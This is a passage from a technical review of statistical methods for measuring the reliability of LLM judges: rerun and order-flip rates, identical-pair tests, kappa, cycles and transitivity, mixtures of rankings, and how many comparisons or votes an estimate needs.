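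Zhu proposes computing every coefficient twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on error-free verdicts. If the two values are close, the coefficient gives little information about the judge. This check is useful, but it requires gold labels, which the evaluator lacks. An evaluator could still run it on a small labelled subset or on answers built from known statements, as Zhu did.

For evaluators with no labels, Zhu recommends varying the wording of the scoring instruction. The design has one judge score the same 210 answers under three paraphrases and splits the variance into answers, phrasing and a remainder. Reliability for a single phrasing is then

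Φ = answer variance / (answer variance + phrasing variance + remainder)

In a simulation where the judge always gave the same score under the same wording, reruns would have shown perfect reliability. Varying the phrasing gave a phrasing variance of 0.177 and an average Φ of 0.865. Three phrasings are too few to estimate Φ precisely. In 200 simulated studies of that judge, the middle 90% of Φ values ran from 0.667 to 0.988.

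The recommendation brings Zhu close to the optimists. Both sides accept that an evaluator can learn about the judge by changing a condition, and KR-20 fails because nothing about the judge changes. Comparing swaps of the answer order with plain reruns does change a condition. The sceptics are still right that the result depends on the test set, since the same position bias produces a large difference between swaps and reruns on close pairs and almost none on easy ones. Neither KR-20 nor this comparison reveals a bias that persists under every condition the evaluator tries.

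### Items with a known answer by construction

If the two answers in a pair are identical, the correct verdict is a tie, so nobody needs to label it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names this test after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Two Qwen judges each compared 102 answers with exact copies of those answers, under both a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither judge preferred one copy to the other in any of the four tests, which puts the true rate of such preferences below about 2.9% in each test, with 95% confidence.

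A judge that always declared a tie would pass the identical-pair test perfectly, so passing it is weak evidence that a judge can recognise the better of two different answers. The researchers also paired each answer with a worse one. Under the neutral prompt, the judges chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. Under the strict prompt, they did so only 59% and 79% of the time, although they did just as well on identical pairs.

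Tests that use identical pairs can also miss position bias. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called all 40 pairs of identical texts ties, but it picked the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. It also picked a winner every time it compared two blank answers, so evaluators should report blank items separately.

For pairs of equal quality, Usami and colleagues split the rate of false preferences into three parts:

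false preferences = same answer wins twice + same position wins twice + ½ × (one win and one tie)

Each term on the right is a share of pairs. For Llama, nearly all false preferences came from position. Qwen2.5 14B preferred the same answer in both orders on 27 of the 60 pairs and the same position on 32. These counts could reflect a mixture of two biases or random choice, since a judge that tossed a coin on every call would produce about 30 of each. The researchers ran the judge once per order at temperature 0, so only reruns could show whether its preferences were stable. They also did not check independently that the differently worded answers were equally good.

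Evaluators can build many other tests of this kind. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, that generates test suites for any judge and scoring guide. According to Usami and colleagues, the tests change an answer's formatting, wording or length, or alter it so that the correct verdict flips. The results apply only to errors that someone thought to build into the tests, and constructed answers may be easier to judge than real ones. Zhu's judge, for example, mostly had to detect whether a known sentence was present.

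### Biases that survive every variation

A verdict can stay the same under every change the evaluator makes and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where each pair has a correct verdict. When a judge preferred the same answer in both orders, it was right on 60% to 69% of pairs. When its preference changed with the order, it was right on 47% to 51%, which is close to chance. Discarding verdicts that flip therefore improves accuracy, but 31% to 40% of the remaining verdicts are still wrong.

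Finding those errors requires gold labels, though a few can be enough to answer a narrow question. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used a small set of trusted verdicts to decide whether to correct a judge for length. They applied the correction only if the corrected scores agreed with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With ten or more trusted verdicts, the procedure never applied a correction in 6,000 trials where length reflected real quality. It was also cautious when length was irrelevant, applying the correction in only 34% of trials with ten trusted verdicts and 59% with forty. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge could supply the trusted verdicts, but this works only if that judge doesn't share the bias. On one of their test sets, GPT-4 itself tended to rank longer answers higher.

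The table sets out which errors change each statistic and which ones it misses.

| Statistic | Errors that change it | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate or rerun disagreement, order fixed | Random noise | Any bias that repeats, including position bias |
| Order flip rate | Random noise and position effects, mixed together | Preferences for length, style or other content |
| Order flip rate minus rerun disagreement | Position effects | Preferences for content; weak position effects, especially on easy pairs |
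| Share of calls that pick the first answer | An overall lean towards one position | Position effects that cancel out between pairs |
| Kappa or alpha, reruns of one judge | Random noise, relative to the spread of verdicts | Any bias that repeats |
| Kappa or alpha, different judges | Random noise and differences in standards | Errors that the judges share |
| Cycle count or zeta | Random noise, stable contradictions, and position bias if the order varies | Any bias that ranks the answers consistently, such as a preference for length |
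| Severity in an item-response model | Harshness compared with the rest of the panel | Harshness or leniency that the whole panel shares |
| Infit and outfit | Irregular scores, from random noise or from different priorities | Severity and shared preferences |
| Marginal reliability | Random noise, relative to the spread in quality | Biases that become part of the estimated quality |
| Variance components | Effects of every condition that the evaluator varied | Effects of conditions that stayed fixed; errors that all judges share |
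| KR-20 | Scattered errors, which lower it, and errors clustered within answers, which can raise it | Any error whose effect the design of the test set hides or offsets |
| Preferences between identical answers | Invented preferences | Biases that appear only when the answers differ; a habit of declaring ties |
| Difference between two versions of a prompt | Effects of whatever changed between the versions | Errors common to both versions; which version is right |

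## Whether cycles are random error or stable conflicting preferences

Researchers disagree about why judges' verdicts form cycles. One explanation is that a judge has a single ranking and departs from it at random, so cycles measure noise. Another is that the judge has no single ranking. It may switch between several coherent rankings, or weigh different qualities in different comparisons. The cause matters because averaging more verdicts removes random error but not cycles that come from conflicting preferences.

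*Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a method for cleaning up a judge's verdicts before using them in training, and assumes that most cycles are random errors. It acknowledges that answers with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, could produce real cycles, in which case the method might discard valid preferences.

### How one ranking produces cycles by chance

The usual model of a single noisy ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

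P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)]

An answer that is stronger by 0.5 wins 62% of comparisons, and one that is stronger by 2 wins 88%. Suppose A is stronger than B by some gap, and B is stronger than C by the same gap. If the judge compares each pair once, the chance of a cycle is:

| Gap between neighbours | A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
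| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

Cycles should therefore be common among answers of similar quality and rare among answers that differ clearly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this pattern with GPT-4-Turbo, which compared answers that several sets of three models gave to the AlpacaEval prompts. Its preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the difference in quality, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Answer order affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments on more than 96% of prompts.

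The GPT-4-Turbo result supports the noise account less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues used the judge's token probabilities for choosing each answer, averaged over both orders, rather than single verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities always favour the stronger answer, so they can't form a cycle. Small variations between calls could still create one among near-ties. But some cycles remained on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of the three preferences, and the researchers suggest that the judge's criteria can work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality. The conflict account also predicts more cycles among answers of similar quality, because such answers often have different strengths.

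Later results are also mixed. Wang, Zhang and Choi found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, as the noise account predicts. But they also found that step-by-step reasoning made a judge's pairwise verdicts more accurate and more intransitive, and Xu and colleagues saw the same rise in intransitivity. If cycles came only from errors, better accuracy should have reduced them. This may be because a judge that reasons first commits to a single line of argument, so its final probabilities no longer show how close the decision was. Jahan and colleagues still found cycles with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

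### How coherent rankings combine into a cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that voters with coherent rankings can have an incoherent majority. Suppose three voters rank three candidates from best to worst:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three voters put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though no voter contradicts themselves.

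A single judge would behave the same way if it drew one of these rankings at random on each call. It would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on two thirds of calls. The flip rate on every pair would be 33%, so the judge would look very noisy on reruns. Individual verdicts would change at random, but the mix of rankings would be stable, and so would the cycle in the majority verdicts.

The strength of such a cycle is limited, because at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true in any one ranking. For a mixture of rankings, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all exceed two thirds. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives an equivalent inequality for mixtures of rankings. A judge that makes each of the three choices on 90% of calls has a total of 2.7, so no mixture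 of coherent rankings can explain its verdicts.

A judge that weighs several qualities could go beyond this limit. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked students to choose between pairs of health states such as these:

| Option | Risk of immediate death | Further years of life | Days with migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
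| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

Suppose someone always picks the option that is better on more of the three attributes. They choose B over A for its extra years and fewer migraines, C over B for its lower risk and extra years, and A over C for its lower risk and fewer migraines. This rule involves no randomness, so it produces the same cycle every time. A judge could also produce cycles if it picked whichever answer was better on more of accuracy, clarity and brevity. A judge that instead gave each answer a weighted total score and picked the higher one would never produce a cycle.

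People rarely seem to follow the counting rule. In Schmidt and Stolpe's main test, only one of 98 students gave the cycle the rule predicts for these options, and only two did for a second set. In psychology, *Transitivity of preferences* showed that data from many experiments designed to elicit cycles are consistent with mixtures of coherent rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* found that very few people systematically violated transitivity when choosing between gambles.

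Language-model judges respond to several qualities at once. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the losing answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open-weight judges then changed their pairwise preference in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when they scored each answer separately. This doesn't show that competing qualities cause cycles, because a judge that gave assertiveness a fixed bonus would still rank all answers in a single order.

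### Strong stochastic transitivity

Researchers can test the single-ranking account without assuming the exact Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a judge picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires

P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C)

A single ranking must satisfy this condition if the noise is independent and equally large for every answer. The chance that the stronger answer wins then depends only on the gap in strength and never falls as the gap grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. In Condorcet's cycle, A beats C on only one third of calls, but the condition requires at least two thirds.

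The condition can also fail when there is no cycle and only one ranking. Let B be a copy of A with one added mistake, and let C be a completely different answer of slightly lower quality. The judge might pick A over B on 95% of calls because the mistake is easy to see, B over C on 60% and A over C on 61%. The majority verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, but 61% is far below 95%. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* warns that Bradley–Terry assumptions can fail when items differ in several respects or when some resemble each other.

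### Testing seven models for a single ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

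The researchers ordered the items by average win rate. For every triple, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, counting zero if it met the condition. They then fitted a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates, and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets from a single noisy ranking. If the real average shortfall was larger than nearly all the simulated ones, they rejected the single-ranking explanation.

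They rejected it in nearly all cases. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Prompt wording and answer order don't explain the result, because the excess shortfall remained significant when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. The excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points across models and tasks.

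Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identical noise can explain the verdicts. But the simulated judge's win rate for a pair depends only on the difference in win share, so a judge with a single ranking could also fail the test if its verdicts were noisier for some pairs than for others with the same difference.

### Fitting a mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. On each call, the judge draws ranking *k* with probability *w*ₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability *u*ₖ and otherwise follows the ranking, which gives

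P(A beats B) = Σ *w*ₖ [*u*ₖ/2 + (1 − *u*ₖ) / (1 + e^−(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ))]

Suppose a judge's preferences mix two rankings. A leads B by 2 logits in the first, which has weight 0.7, and B leads A by 2 logits in the second, which has weight 0.3. If the judge picks at random on 10% of calls, A wins 64% of comparisons.

The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, which is the exponential of the weights' entropy. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. For human choices in the runaway-car task, the fitted model has three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.6 effective rankings. The ranking with the most weight gives priority to sparing children and pregnant women, and the second gives priority to sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

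| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 (poor fit) | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 (poor fit) | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 (poor fit) | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 (poor fit) | 1.0 | 1.1 |

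The best evidence for several rankings comes from a prediction test. The researchers hid every verdict on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates. In most cases the mixture of rankings did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the runaway-car and half-life tasks. Overfitting to quirks of individual pairs can't explain these gains, because the test pairs were not used in the fitting.

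The number of rankings is much less certain. Eight of the 28 combinations of model and task need only one, and in four others the fitting procedure converged poorly. In tests on simulated data, the estimates were less accurate with five rankings, especially for rankings with little weight. The paper reports good recovery for up to four rankings, but its simulations used only one, two, three and five. Counts of 4.5 to 4.9 are close to the fitted model's maximum of five, so they may reflect that limit more than the judge.

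The results from the two parts of the study are also hard to reconcile. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excess shortfalls on half-lives, about 8 percentage points, yet the mixture model gave it a single ranking for that task. Something other than competing rankings must be causing violations there, perhaps noise that differs from pair to pair. On jokes and city populations, the mixture model found several rankings for most language models but predicted hidden pairs only slightly better than a single ranking did, or no better.

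Even a well-supported second ranking doesn't necessarily reflect different values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking put Denver 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, so all three were wrong. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. None of their tasks had a model judge two answers to the same question, so the study doesn't show how many cycles in ordinary evaluations come from competing rankings.

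### What averaging does to a conflict

More verdicts bring the estimated ranking closer to the judge's own if cycles come from noise, but if they come from conflicting preferences, more verdicts can give a precise estimate of a ranking the judge never uses. Suppose a judge uses the ranking A, B, C on 40% of calls, B, C, A on 35% and C, A, B on 25%. It picks A over B 65% of the time, B over C 75% and C over A 60%. The average win rates are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many verdicts on each pair ranks them B, A, C. The judge never uses that ranking, which puts B above A even though the judge usually picks A over B.

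When a ranking built from contradictory judgments decides who gets help first, as in the homelessness and emergency-care tests by Pokharel and colleagues, a person's place can depend on how the ranking method happens to resolve the contradictions. The researchers describe this as a problem of procedural fairness.

Averaging over many different questions does less harm. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. The ranking still depended on which model served as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same position for every choice of opponent.

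### Repeating the same triple

An evaluator can often tell the two causes apart by repeating the three comparisons in a cycle many times, with caching off and both orders used equally. The original verdicts should not count, because the evaluator chose the triple for having formed a cycle. Suppose the evaluator takes a majority vote over 25 new calls for each pair:

| Judge | Chance of a cycle, one call per pair | Chance of a cycle, majority of 25 calls |
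|---|---|---|
| One ranking, neighbours 0.5 apart | 21% | 1.6% |
| Condorcet's three rankings, drawn equally often | 33% | 88% |

Taking the majority vote over more calls removes most random cycles and makes structured ones clearer. But if all three answers are equally strong, the majority votes form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many calls the evaluator makes. A second batch of calls would help identify these cycles, because a cycle among ties usually disappears or changes direction.

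If a cycle persists and the three win rates around it add up to clearly more than 2, a mixture of rankings can't explain them. The judge may be following a rule that produces cycles, like the counting rule, or making a stable error on one of the pairs.

If a cycle disappears, the judge could still have conflicting rankings. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C on 60% of calls and the exact reverse on 40%. It then picks A over B, B over C and A over C on 60% of calls each. The majority verdicts are coherent, strong stochastic transitivity holds, and the win rates are the same as for a judge that has one ranking and errs on 40% of calls. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) make a similar point about people. Choosing by a random procedure also produces few cycles among three options, so a low count doesn't prove that someone has one stable ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

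The test is less informative for judges whose verdicts hardly vary. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked GPT-6 Luna which of two European political parties was further to the right, and 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B. With a judge as certain as GPT-6 Luna, most cycles would reappear however many times the evaluator repeated identical calls, including cycles caused by an arbitrary but stable error on one pair. The evaluator would also have to reword the prompt to see whether the cycle depends on the exact wording.

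## How many comparisons a reliable estimate needs

The number of comparisons needed depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Measuring a judge's noise rate takes a few calls on each of many items, while reliably determining its verdict on a single item can take dozens of calls. To rank systems, the evaluator needs many items and often several judges, and extra calls don't help if the judge consistently prefers the wrong system.

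### The noise rate of a judge

Suppose an evaluator runs a judge twice on each of *N* items, and the two verdicts differ on a share *d* of them. The 95% margin of error for the rerun disagreement rate is approximately

±1.96 × √[*d*(1 − *d*) / *N*]

If *d* is 14%, the margin is about 7 points with 100 items and 3 points with 600. Comparing two judges takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates *d*₁ and *d*₂, using separate items for each judge, the evaluator needs about

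*N* = 7.85 × [*d*₁(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂(1 − *d*₂)] / (*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

items per judge. For rates of 14% and 10%, that is about 1,000 items each.

The margin formula is a poor approximation when there are few items or few disagreements. With 2 disagreements in 20 items, it gives a range of −3% to 23%. The Wilson interval, which can't go below zero, runs from 3% to 30%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items.

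If no verdict changes in *N* comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. In Ayyagari's tests at temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rerun disagreement rate of only 0.13% on Arena-Hard. Two runs of such a judge on 100 items would show no changes 88% of the time, but a judge with a 3% rate could also produce that result.

For a fixed number of calls, running many items twice is usually best. The table compares three ways to use 200 calls on a judge with a rerun disagreement of 14%, under two assumptions about how the noise is spread across items. In the first case, either verdict is equally likely on 28% of items, and the verdict never changes on the rest. In the second, every item is equally noisy.

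| Design | Margin if the noise is concentrated | Margin if every item is equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 2 runs each | ±7 points | ±7 points |
| 20 items, 10 runs each | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 4 items, 50 runs each | ±22 points | ±6 points |

Real judges are closer to the first case. When Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on Arena-Hard, only 12.5% of the comparisons changed verdict, but two runs disagreed on those about 40% of the time. Yagubyan's study shows how imprecise an estimate from few items can be. GPT-4o-mini gave 1,450 pairwise verdicts on 29 tasks, yet the 95% interval for its mean flip rate ran from 7.7% to 19.4%. With the same number of calls, the study could have covered 725 tasks twice and measured rerun disagreement to within about 3 points.

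Two calls per condition are also enough to separate rerun noise from the effect of prompt wording. Verdict frequencies under different wordings will differ by chance even when the wording has no effect. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* shows that this chance variation inflates the estimated effect of wording, and that comparing only distinct calls removes the inflation.

To test the correction, the researchers gave a Qwen judge identical prompts labelled as different wordings. With two calls per condition, the estimated disagreement added by wording was 4.1 points without the correction and −0.5 with it. On real rewordings, the correction reversed the order of two judges. Qwen3.6's estimate fell from 2.5 points to 0.5, while Gemma 3's fell from 1.9 to 1.8. The reversal may not hold on other items, because the interval that allows for the choice of items just includes zero.

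### Kappa and cycle rates

Kappa's standard error depends on how often chance alone would produce agreement. An approximate formula is

SE(κ) = √[*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *N*] / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the earlier examples of two runs over 100 answers, with 92% raw agreement, this gives about 0.24 when 94% of the verdicts are passes and 0.05 when half are. Matching the precision of the balanced case would take about twenty times as many answers.

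The approximation treats *p*ₑ as known exactly. The full large-sample formula also allows for errors in *p*ₑ, which partly offset the errors in *p*ₒ when labels are skewed, so it lowers the first standard error to 0.18 and the ratio to about eleven. With either formula, a kappa of 0.29 from 100 skewed verdicts is too imprecise to tell us much about the judge.

Distinguishing two similar kappas takes hundreds of items even when the labels are balanced. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a medical review, gives the example of two readers who score scans as 0 or 1. A study needs 503 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that their kappa is above 0.60 when its true value is 0.70.

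Cycle counts look more precise than they are, because triples share pairs. Ten answers have 120 triples but only 45 pairs, and one wrong verdict on a distant pair can create several cycles at once. Suppose each verdict departs from the true order with probability *e*. The variance of the number of cycles among *n* answers is then

(1 − 2*e*)² *e*(1 − *e*) × Σ (*n* − *g*)(*g* − 1)² + 3*e*²(1 − *e*)² × C(*n*, 3)

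where *g* is the number of places between two answers in the true order, and the sum runs from *g* = 2 to *n* − 1. The first term comes from triples that share a pair.

If *e* is 10%, the expected cycle rate is 9%. With ten answers, the margin is about ±10 points, though treating the 120 triples as independent would give ±5. The coefficient of consistency, zeta, would average 0.73, with a margin of ±0.29. With 30 answers, the margin is ±3 points, because the 4,060 triples give only as much precision as about 390 independent ones. The number of verdicts, 435 in this case, is therefore a better guide to precision than the number of triples.

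An evaluator with 300 verdicts could compare all pairs among 25 answers to one question, or compare three answers to each of 100 questions. Under this model, the first design has the smaller margin, about ±3.5 points compared with ±5.6. But it measures the cycle rate on only one question, so the second design is usually more useful.

### A stable verdict on one item

Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on an item with probability *p*, and there are only two possible verdicts. If the calls are independent and *k* is odd, the probability that a majority of *k* calls matches the usual verdict is

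P(majority matches) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

Suppose each call to a judge independently returns its more likely verdict with probability *p*. If *p* = 0.9, the majority of three calls matches that verdict with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. When the two options are close, the number of calls needed for the majority to match it 95% of the time is roughly 2.7*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − ½)², which grows rapidly as *p* approaches one half.

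| Chance that one call gives the usual verdict | Votes needed for 95% stability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Yagubyan measured the same relationship by drawing samples from 50 trials and checking how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. On average, about 3 trials were enough for a 90% match rate and 11 for 95%.

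Applying the binomial formula to the average flip rate underestimates how many votes are needed. It gives only 3 votes for 95%, because it assumes that the judge gives its usual verdict 86.4% of the time on every task. In fact, the flips are concentrated in a minority of tasks. Voting quickly makes verdicts reliable on tasks that are already fairly stable, but it helps much less on tasks near an even split.

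The abstract of Yagubyan's paper understates how many trials hard tasks need. It says the number needed for 95% rises to 15 on high-variance questions. In the results, however, 15 trials give only 90% on the 15 tasks with a mean flip rate of at least 10%, and even 50 trials fall short of 95%. On the other 14 tasks, 3 trials are enough for 95%.

The 50-trial majority is also an uncertain reference. If a judge picks A on 60% of calls, B will win a majority of 50 trials about 6% of the time, and the trials will split evenly another 4%. Yagubyan recommends at least 10 trials at temperature 0, but the curve comes from trials at temperature 1, where verdicts vary much more.

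All these figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B check coding work against scoring criteria with known verdicts. The judge was wrong in most of its nine runs on 19.8% of the criteria. On these criteria, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, a three-vote majority 6.5% and a seven-vote majority 2.4%. A nine-vote majority was never right, because the researchers used the same nine runs to select these criteria.

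An evaluator can make more calls for some items than for others. Yagubyan suggests screening all items with 5 to 10 trials and then giving the uncertain ones 20 to 50. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of calls among answers whose pointwise scores are not equally noisy. To measure every answer equally precisely, the evaluator should make the number of calls for each answer proportional to the variance of its scores. If one answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and another's 0.5, the first needs four times as many calls.

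### Averaging repeated scores

When an evaluator averages *n* scores for the same answer, random noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The scores in Yagubyan's study had a typical standard deviation of 0.6 points on the 10-point scale, so a single score has a 95% margin of ±1.2 points and an average of ten has ±0.4. The two answers to each task differed by an average of 0.36 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.19 with GPT-4o-mini. The evaluator would need about 22 scores per answer in the first case and 77 in the second to reduce the 95% margin on the difference to the size of the difference itself.

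The formula that McDonald's omega reduces to when all runs are equally good is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for *n* gives the number of runs needed to raise a single-run reliability of *r* to a target of *R*:

*n* = *R*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *R*)]

GPT-4o-mini's single-run reliability was 0.575, so it needs three runs to reach 0.8 and seven to reach 0.9. GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.774, so it needs two runs to reach 0.8 and three to reach 0.9.

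Researchers also apply the formula to panels of different judges. It assumes that all the judges are equally reliable and equally correlated with each other, which is harder to defend for such panels. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the formula for a panel of five judges from several providers and treats the result as an upper bound, because these judges don't fully meet those conditions.

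The Spearman–Brown formula counts everything a judge repeats as signal, including its stable errors. The effective-votes formula, which gave Kohli's nine judges the weight of 2.18 independent ones, counts repeated errors as lost information.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied the effective-votes formula to repeated ratings by the same judge, using the correlation between ratings among items with the same correct label. Ten ratings by Gemma 3 1B were equivalent to 1.12 independent ratings, and ten by Qwen3 1.7B were equivalent to 1.81. Twenty ratings would be equivalent to 1.12 for Gemma and 1.89 for Qwen.

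### Larger juries

If a judge's errors repeat, a jury of several calls to it is barely more accurate than one call. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with known correct verdicts. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Even this small gain is doubtful. It amounts to about eight pairs, while the 95% interval for the single judge runs from 41.6% to 51.1%. Voting should also not have helped, because the judge was wrong more often than right, and a five-vote majority with independent errors would have been right on only 43% of pairs. The votes were probably near copies of each other. The error correlation within juries of one Qwen3 model was between 0.94 and 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones.

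Juries of one MiniMax model had lower error correlations, from 0.66 to 0.71, but five of their votes were still equivalent to fewer than 1.4 independent votes. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that allowed for the measured correlation. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than predicted under the assumption of independent errors. To choose a jury size, an evaluator therefore needs to estimate the error correlation, which requires some gold labels.

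Evaluators who use a jury should count each answer pair, rather than each vote, as one observation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on its main test set and 2.89 on a safety dataset. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a significance test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent exaggerates the evidence. The paper recommends a test that uses each pair once.

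### Comparing two systems

The simplest way to compare two systems is to have a judge choose between their answers to *N* questions. If one system wins a share *w* of them, the 95% margin of error is ±1.96 × √[*w*(1 − *w*)/*N*]. An evaluator needs about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split, and about 4,900 for a true win rate of 52%. *N* counts distinct questions, so judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls but doesn't increase *N*.

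If the judge instead scores each answer separately, both systems should answer the same questions. Some questions produce low scores for every system, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes that shared variation. If the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.7 across questions, the difference has 30% of the variance it would have with separate sets of questions, so the evaluator needs 30% as many questions per system for the same precision.

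*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from randomness in a model's output, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated calls reduces only prediction noise, so it can't remove all the uncertainty in a comparison.

The best number of runs per question depends on how much a new question costs. If adding a question costs as much as *c* judge calls, the best number is about

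runs = √(*c* × rerun variance / variance between questions)

If rerun variance is half the variance between questions and a new question costs the same as one call, the formula gives 0.7 runs per question, so the evaluator should run each question once. If experts have to write the questions and each costs as much as 20 calls, three runs per question are best. On a knowledge test, Messing found that calling the model three times per question gave larger errors than spending the same budget on more questions and prompt wordings.

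Ayyagari's leaderboard experiment gave a similar result. Two runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge disagreed on about 5% of verdicts, but the sets of the top one, three and five of the ten models were the same in all ten runs. These sets were less stable with noisier judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

The choice of questions caused most of the uncertainty in the ranking. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, resampling the 500 questions left six of the nine neighbouring pairs statistically indistinguishable. Adding the judge's rerun noise didn't increase that number, and across seven combinations of judge and benchmark it added at most one pair. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns per judge, which is a good way to measure a judge's stability, but this evidence suggests that using the extra calls on new questions would reduce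 the ranking's uncertainty more.

### The ceiling with one judge

Adding questions stops helping if different judges favour different systems. A judge that likes one system's style will tend to like it on every question, so this preference doesn't average out. Anand measured the effect by having nine judges score 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The error variance of a system's average score, when comparing it with other systems, is

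error variance = (system×item)/*I* + (system×judge)/*J* + (system×item×judge)/(*IJ*) + rerun/(*IJR*)

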